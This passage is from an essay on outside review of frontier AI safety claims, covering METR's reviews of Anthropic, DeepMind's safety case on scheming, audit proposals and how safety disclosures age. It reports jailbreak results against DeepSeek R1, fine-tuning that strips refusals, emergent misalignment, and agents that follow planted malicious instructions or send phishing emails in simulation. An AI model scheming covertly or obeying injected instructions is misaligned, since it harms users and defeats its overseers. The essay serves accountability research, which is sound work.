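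METR published two reviews from this deeper look in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but argued that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then. This disagreement was more precise than any METR had expressed before.

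The other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

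METR could publish everything it wrote when it had little access, but had to withhold most of its best evidence once it had a lot. This is probably hard to avoid, since a company's most informative data are often also the most valuable to its competitors. Withholding evidence makes the reviewers' judgement much more important. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different team might have interpreted it differently, and outsiders can't check METR's reading against the evidence.

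### DeepMind's safety case on scheming

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low) for Gemini 2.5 Pro so that others could examine it. The safety case addressed scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which avoided the harder task of proving that it had good intentions.

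Let *H* be severe harm from scheming, *S* the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans, and *A* situational awareness, meaning the model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The argument is then

$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The first premise is that a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm. The second, which DeepMind supported with tests, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows.

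*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six people from Arcadia Impact, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Together they spent about 600 hours, at least ten times what the NeurIPS proposal would allow its confidential panel for one paper. They used Assurance 2.0, a method developed for safety-critical engineering in which reviewers break the argument into claims and look for anything that could defeat each one. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

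The reviewers found the first premise poorly supported. DeepMind argued in part that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind described its evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph drawing an analogy with human employees. They offered two counterexamples. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

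CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital does not meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Both incidents were accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can fail badly, but not that a model with bad intentions could rely on such a failure. Even so, DeepMind's claim was sweeping, so one good counterexample is enough to show that it needs a better argument.

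The reviewers had to supply their own definition of severe harm because DeepMind's paper had none. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees. Most strikingly, they couldn't find out whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it purely as research. Someone at DeepMind could have answered these questions in an afternoon, and a journal editor could have insisted on answers. Some of the reviewers' other objections, such as that the paper departed from the standard format for safety cases, seem much less important.

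They recommend that developers give reviewers a model of the system, a description of where it will run and an analysis of how it could cause harm. They also suggest asking how long a safety case remains valid, since developers are trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. These recommendations would work equally well as instructions to journal referees.

### Competitors testing each other's models

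In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, which kept them from making things up but also made them less useful. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with harmful requests, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better.

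Few reviewers could be more expert, and each company used tests that the other had not designed or trained for. A competitor also has an obvious motive to look for faults. But a company that will be reviewed in return has a motive to be polite, and a reader can't tell which motive was stronger. The exercise also covered only how the models behaved. Neither company examined the other's training data or internal risk assessments, so the exercise tested the models but not the claims in the system cards.

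### How these reviewers compare with journal referees

| | Journal referees | Readers of public documents | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Manuscript, plus what the authors supply | Public documents | Private reports; since October 2026, close to that of staff |
| Expertise | Editor tries to match it to the paper | Depends on who takes an interest | Specialists in frontier risks |
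| Who chooses them | Editor | They choose themselves | Anthropic |
| Payment | Usually none | None known from the developer | No cash, but free use of models |
| Power to delay | Editor can delay the paper | None | None over a model's release |
| Must the developer answer? | Yes, if it wants to publish | No | No, though Anthropic often has |

METR gets much more access than journal referees do. *Nature*'s referees had DeepSeek's manuscript and open weights but could not see inside the company, and a journal is very unlikely to be able to get its referees six weeks, or even six days, with a developer's internal systems. METR probably also has more expertise, at least on risks from autonomous models. For biological risks, Anthropic also works with SecureBio.

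Readers of public documents have the best claim to independence because they need nothing from the developer. They can be as harsh as they like, but they can only find what is in the documents or obviously missing from them. GPT-4's reviewers could see that OpenAI hadn't described its training data, and Simula could see that Anthropic had buried bad results. Neither could have discovered that a company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

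Journals do better on the last two rows, though by less than it seems. An editor can refuse to publish until the authors answer, which none of these outside reviewers can do. But the editor controls only the paper, and DeepSeek's model stayed online throughout the review. METR's verdicts also came after release. Neither journals nor these outside reviewers can delay a model's release.

### Auditors instead of referees

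Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose making this kind of private review routine. They define an audit as a third party's rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would look at the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally, because even a well-tested model can be dangerous if the company is badly run.

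The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best of current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues want this as a baseline for every frontier developer, and they want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. At the second level, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. At the fourth and highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to do the third or fourth. METR's new access to Anthropic seems to be somewhere between the first two levels, since it is deep but has so far concentrated on a few risks.

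Auditors could interview staff and see training processes, records of how the company uses its computers, and minutes of its safety decisions. The company could correct factual errors in the report but not influence the conclusions. The company's board would get the full text, and the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Each finding would list the assumptions behind it and lapse when one of them stopped being true, which no journal paper does.

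Several parts of the plan are meant to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company, and staff would have to wait before moving between the company and an audit firm in either direction. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees accounting firms in the United States. The proposal relies on insurers and government purchasing rules to get developers to take part.

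Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that are natural candidates to carry out these audits, so they have an interest in the idea. Auditing is still a good idea for claims that have a definite answer. In the August risk report, for example, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests, had a gap that the company hadn't noticed for eleven months. An auditor with access to the system's records could plausibly have found the gap much sooner, while referees reading a paper about the classifier would almost certainly have missed it.

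Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI. Companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify, Cotra writes, and researchers have no settled way of measuring it. Cotra would prefer third parties to investigate open questions, as scientists do, and to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could form their own opinions, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

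The disagreement is mostly about which claims are at issue. An auditor can check whether a filter was running, but whether a model would turn against its developer is still a research problem. Cotra's remedy also depends on the developer's cooperation. Six weeks after her essay appeared, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's assessment, and Brundage and colleagues would say that this is why auditors are necessary.

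### When the developer picks its reviewer

The harshest critic of METR's role is SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges points out that a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR's staff would know this and might hold back criticism.

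Gyges also thinks METR is too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost it a great deal. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, so it is much smaller than a company that employs thousands.

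Anthropic's own conditions for independence are that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the first condition, but it is less clear that it meets the second, because an organisation that studies frontier models can't do much without access to them. Gyges has no good evidence for calling Amodei's comparison a malicious lie, but the essay's points about revocable access and free model use are fair.

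METR's published reviews are some evidence that it isn't a captured reviewer. It has called Anthropic's reasoning inadequate, caught a counting error, concluded that monitoring was weaker than it looked and suggested that the company had missed its own warning threshold. But in October 2025 and in May, October and November 2026, it also agreed with Anthropic's overall rating of the risk. We would expect this if the risk was low, but also if METR was willing to criticise everything except the conclusion that mattered most to the company. The absence of a catastrophe since then doesn't help much to decide between these explanations, because a catastrophe would have been unlikely even if the risk had been several times higher than METR thought.

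Journal referees have conflicts of interest too, but authors don't choose them and can't dismiss them over reports they dislike. A developer could move closer to that arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign reviewers for a fixed term, with access the developer couldn't withdraw early. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Until such a model exists, the best available sign of a reviewer's independence is a willingness to publish unwelcome findings, which the public can see only if the developer allows their publication.

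## How long publication takes and how quickly the findings age

Reviews outside journals can also come late. METR published its verdicts after customers had started using Anthropic's models. For five papers discussed earlier, the table compares the date of the first unreviewed account of a model or finding with the date of the journal version. For GPT-4, the dates are those of OpenAI's system card and the journal critique of it by Gallifant and colleagues.

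| Subject | Unreviewed account | Journal version | Gap | Next version of the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22 January 2025 | 17 September 2025 | 238 days | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Emergent misalignment (GPT-4o) | February 2025 | 14 January 2026 | About 11 months | GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 |
| Med-PaLM | 26 December 2022 | 12 July 2023 | 198 days | Med-PaLM 2, March 2023 |
| AlphaFold 3 | None | 8 May 2024 | None | None by publication |
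| GPT-4's system card | 14 March 2023 | 18 January 2024 | 310 days | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 |

In four of the five cases, the developer had released or announced a newer version before the journal paper came out.

AlphaFold 3 is the exception. *Nature* received the paper (Abramson, 2024) on 19 December 2023, accepted it on 29 April 2024 and published it nine days later, 141 days after receiving it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024) introduced the model together with the *Nature* paper, so the public never had to rely on an unreviewed account. But biologists spent those 141 days without a model that DeepMind already had in some form. A company whose rivals release new chatbots every few weeks would find such a delay much harder to accept.

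By contrast, the main score in the first Med-PaLM paper was out of date by the time a journal published it. Singhal and colleagues posted the preprint in December 2022, and Google announced Med-PaLM 2 about three months later. *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* gives the new model's score on medical licensing questions as 85%, and by June 2023 it had reached 86.5%, according to *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. In July, *Nature* published the first paper, whose abstract still described 67.6% as the state of the art. The journal paper on Med-PaLM 2 took even longer. *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Gottweis and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature Medicine* at least 21 months after Google announced the model.

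### R1's eight months

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and posted the preprint two days later. It submitted the manuscript to *Nature* on 14 February, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed*, and the journal published it 215 days later. This was fast for *Nature*, whose median time from submission to acceptance was 321 days in 2025.

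DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists three models released between the preprint and the journal paper. V3-0324, an update of the ordinary chat model, came out on 24 March. R1-0528 replaced the original R1 on DeepSeek's service on 28 May. V3.1, which can answer with or without written reasoning, replaced both the chat and reasoning models on 21 August. Two more models followed within twelve days of the *Nature* paper.

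R1-0528 was considerably more capable than the model in the paper. It scored 81.0% on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, up from 71.5%, and 87.5% on the 2025 AIME mathematics questions, up from 70.0%. (The *Nature* paper gives the original R1 75% on the 2025 questions, presumably from a separate run.) Someone who used the paper in September to judge how much DeepSeek's reasoning model knew about biology and chemistry would have relied on a GPQA score almost ten points too low, because DeepSeek had replaced the tested model 112 days earlier. An error in that direction makes a model seem less dangerous than it is, which is worse than overestimating the danger.

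The paper was still up to date for the many people running downloaded copies of the original R1. That September, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 was still very competitive for researchers.

### What outsiders had already found

Evidence about R1's safety was public before the model's paper appeared in *Nature*. Singer, Karbasi and colleagues, from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, tested R1 on 50 HarmBench prompts and found a working jailbreak for every one. According to Dyos (2025) in *Fortune*, they published the results on 31 January, eleven days after the model's release. With 50 successes out of 50, the jailbreak success rate across the whole benchmark is very probably above 94%.

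The 100% figure isn't comparable with DeepSeek's own 85.9%. Singer's team counted a prompt as broken if any jailbreak worked on it, whereas DeepSeek appears to have scored each attempt separately. R1 was also less of an outlier than it might seem from that figure. OpenAI's o1 blocked most of the attacks, but commenters on the post noted that GPT-4o's figure was 86%.

Singer and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have weakened R1's safety. Their test could not show this, because they had no differently trained version of R1 to compare it with.

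Three days later, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI published *Illusory Safety*, which answered a question that *Nature*'s referees would later raise and DeepSeek would leave open. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, one of the six smaller models that DeepSeek's safety report doesn't cover. The model refused almost every harmful request before fine-tuning and very few afterwards, when its harmfulness score was above 80%. Fine-tuning had much the same effect on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the weakness is common to models that outsiders can fine-tune, not specific to DeepSeek's.

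By the time the *Nature* paper came out, its most alarming result was already known. DeepSeek added mostly detail, including results by topic and language, the effect of its filter, and the standards the filter applies. The comparison with V3 was also new, and it is better evidence than Cisco had that R1's reasoning training was the cause. A business hosting R1 could use all of this, but some had been hosting it since January. DeepSeek could have posted the safety tests separately as soon as it had finished them.

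The US government published its own tests 13 days after the *Nature* paper. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models. The press release is openly partisan, quoting the Commerce Secretary's declaration that "American AI dominates", but the gap in the results is too large to dismiss for that reason. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center called R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the newer V3.1 was no improvement in security.

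NIST also tested the models as agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulation. DeepSeek's safety report has no test of this kind. The omission mattered more for V3.1, which DeepSeek advertised as better at agent tasks, than for the original R1, which people mainly used to answer questions.

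### Shorter intervals in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days later. If it had submitted a paper on Fable 5 to *Nature* on the day of release, the paper would have come out on 28 October at AlphaFold 3's pace, 12 days before Fable 5.2. At R1's pace, it would come out on 10 January 2027.

If a reviewed paper appears *L* days after a model's release and the developer replaces the model after *T* days, the paper is available for this share of the model's time as the current version:

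$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{L}{T}\right)$$

A journal paper on Fable 5 would cover about 8% of the period if it were published at AlphaFold 3's pace, and none of it at R1's. To cover 90%, the journal would have to publish within 15 days, which is barely enough time to find referees.

DeepSeek releases new versions even faster. It released a preview of V4-Flash on 24 April 2026, the official version on 31 July, V4.1-Flash on 10 September and an upgrade to V4.1-Flash on 17 October. The intervals were 98, 41 and 37 days. No journal that asks for revisions could keep up with this pace, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports would have trouble too.

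### How a disclosure goes out of date

A disclosure ages most obviously when a newer model replaces the one it describes, but the effect depends on whether the old model stays available. R1's weights are still online, and DeepSeek's figures still describe them. GPT-4 is closed, and OpenAI removed it from its developer service on 23 October 2026, so outsiders can no longer rerun the tests in its system card. The system card, and to a large extent the critique of it, is now a historical document.

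A model can also change while keeping its name, which is more likely to mislead people. From January 2025, developers could call DeepSeek's reasoning model by the name "deepseek-reasoner", which the company scheduled for retirement in July 2026. By then the name had pointed to seven models in turn, from R1 to V4-Flash, so a safety score for "deepseek-reasoner" without a date is close to meaningless. The same problem affected a medical study, *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses*, which had to report two versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI updated the model while the team was using it, between 11 September and 6 October 2023.

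Some of these updates look minor but could significantly change a model's safety. When DeepSeek released the official V4-Flash in July 2026, it kept the preview's name, architecture and size and redid only the post-training, the later stage in which developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A harmfulness score from April could therefore be badly wrong by August.

The safeguards around a model can change even if the model does not. In November 2026, DeepSeek began to offer developers a safety check that reviews the model's inputs and outputs. DeepSeek tells developers who serve the public to enable it but leaves the choice to them, so two apps can now use the same model with different protection. Any report of a refusal rate for such a model has to include whether the check was on and when the model was tested. New attacks also reduce protection, just as weaker safeguards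 do.

Finally, a test can stop distinguishing between leading models once they all score near the top. NIST later evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro alongside three American models, and all four scored between 87% and 96% on GPQA's hardest set, where R1 had scored 71.5%. The set has 198 questions, so a score of about 90% has a sampling margin of roughly four points either way, and V4 Pro's 90% is indistinguishable from Claude Opus 4.6's 91% or even GPT-5.4 mini's 87%. On PortBench, a private software test that the center built, the same four models ranged from 41% to 78%. A 90% score on GPQA remains accurate, but it is little help in judging which of two leading models knows more, and it doesn't measure how much further either could go on harder questions. HarmBench would have the same problem if every new model refused 99% of its requests.

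These kinds of ageing call for different remedies. Reporting the exact version number is enough when a model changes but keeps its name, and reporting the filter settings is enough for most changes in safeguards. When a model is replaced, the new one has to be tested. If the benchmark has become too easy, running it on the new model is a waste of time, and somebody has to write harder questions.

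### Findings that last longer

OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by the time the emergent misalignment paper appeared in *Nature*, but the paper had lost little of its value. As Nature Asia pointed out in its summary, the effect also occurs in a model from Alibaba, so it doesn't depend on GPT-4o. Few people will need the exact figure of 20% again, because it applies only to GPT-4o.

The long wait even helped this paper somewhat. Betley and colleagues ended the abstract of the conference version, *Emergent Misalignment*, by asking what causes the effect and how to predict and prevent it. In the journal version, they could draw on several later studies of these questions, although they still described many aspects as unresolved.

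Methods stay useful for a long time too. DeepSeek had replaced the model by September 2025, but Sun told Scientific American that almost all of that year's research on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way. Most of the *Nature* paper was about the training method, and the referees' work on it stayed useful much longer than their work on the scores.

Findings that a model is unsafe probably stay accurate longer than findings that it is safe. The *Nature* paper's 85.9% was for the original R1, but it would have been a fair guide to R1-0528, which complied with 94% of malicious requests in the government's test. The two tests used different attacks and questions, so we can't conclude that the problem got worse, only that it persisted. A weakness caused by how a company trains its models usually remains until the company tries to fix it, whereas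 a single new ability, careless update or clever attack can overturn a finding that a model is safe. People deciding whether to rely on an old disclosure should therefore be quicker to discard a claim that a model is safe than a finding that it is not.

### Late system cards and updated preprints

Developers can also be late with their own disclosures, even though nobody else has to approve them. OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT agent that browses the web and writes reports, in early February 2025 and published its system card about three weeks later, on 25 February. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and took about as long to publish a model card. Three weeks is short by a journal's standards, but people were using both products during that time without a safety document for either. Since January 2026, California's law has required covered developers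 to report by the day they deploy a new frontier model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Betley's team reported in *Nature* how badly the model behaved after training on insecure code. This was an unusual case in which a journal, despite being slower, disclosed a weakness that no system card had described.

A card can also be published on time and become outdated when the product changes. OpenAI wrote the deep research card for an agent based on its o3 model, but since February 2026, deep research has run on a model based on GPT-5.2. To judge how safe the agent is now, a user would have to combine the old card with a newer document about the model, and neither would cover the agent running on that model.

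DeepSeek is perhaps the most disappointing case, given what it did for *Nature*. Its change log gives capability scores for most of the models it has released since R1, but no refusal rate or jailbreak result for any of them. The September 2026 entry for V4.1-Flash lists a score of 88.1 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws in software. DeepSeek presents the score as an achievement, but it is also evidence of what the model could do for an attacker. The company may report safety tests elsewhere, since a change log is not a system card. But a developer using the log to choose between versions would see that each model was more capable than the last without learning whether it was safer.

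Preprints are easier to keep current. DeepSeek updated its R1 paper on arXiv in January 2026, and the new version opens with the abstract reviewed at *Nature*. Readers who use only free sources therefore benefited from the review. But the update came more than three months after the journal paper, and anyone who downloaded the latest arXiv version in December 2025 still got a text with no safety measurements.

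Journals can update papers too, but slowly. When DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code on 11 November 2024, it put a notice at the top of its own announcement. Abramson and colleagues added the same information to the journal record 16 days later, in a one-paragraph addendum about where to find the code. A correction to a disputed safety result would very likely take longer, since the editor might want to consult referees again.

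### Faster kinds of review

Conference review is the simplest way to save time. The emergent misalignment team presented its conference version in July 2025, five months after the preprint and six months before the *Nature* paper. Five months is still too slow for a model that lasts 153 days, but reasonable for a finding that will hold for years.

Another option is to publish first and review afterwards. The biology journal *eLife* does something similar. Its editors choose which preprints to send to referees, and the journal publishes those preprints with the referees' reports, whether or not the authors have made changes. A safety paper could appear on release day with a note that review was under way, and the referees' reports could follow within weeks, each published as soon as it was finished. The editor would lose only the power to delay publication until the authors ran another experiment.

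Criticism after publication is fast only if it stays informal. Cisco's team and FAR.AI needed two weeks at most, because they posted their results on their own websites. Gallifant's group published its critique of GPT-4's system card in a journal, 302 days after downloading the card. The journal commentary on the R1 paper appeared at least three months after the *Nature* version and about a year or more after R1's release. Its author recalls in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* having to persuade the editor at the proof stage to correct one wrong word, because the journal allowed only changes that affected the integrity of the science. This process suits a permanent record but is too slow for warning people about a product in use.

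Registered reports are more promising for safety claims. Under this format, which many psychology journals offer, researchers submit their question and method before they collect data. Referees criticise the plan, and the journal agrees to publish whatever results the researchers get by following it. A developer could submit its test plan while the model was in training. The plan would specify the types of question, the number of attempts per question, whether the filter was on, how to judge the answers, and what result would count against releasing the model. Once the model was ready, the developer would run the tests and publish the scores, and the referees would only have to check that it had followed the plan.

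For R1, this would have put most of the 215 days before the release. The referees could have asked for a fine-tuning test while DeepSeek still had time to act on the result. DeepSeek would also have found it harder to praise R1's performance on questions about crime if it had said in advance what rate of unsafe answers it considered acceptable.

The main drawback is that a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it, so an outside body would have to write some of the questions and keep them secret until the end. It would also need to choose some of the attacks at the last moment, since jailbreaks chosen when the plan was written would be old by the release. A developer that disliked its results could withdraw the paper, although a public register of approved plans would at least show that the results were missing. The format also would not help with discoveries like emergent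 misalignment, which hardly anyone would have thought to put in a plan.

A good plan could also work for more than one model. Referees might spend six months on it once, and the developer could then apply it to every update within days, replacing questions that became too easy or too well known. DeepSeek could have done this for all seven models behind "deepseek-reasoner". The simpler tests, at least, would have been cheap, since Singer and colleagues spent less than $50 on theirs.
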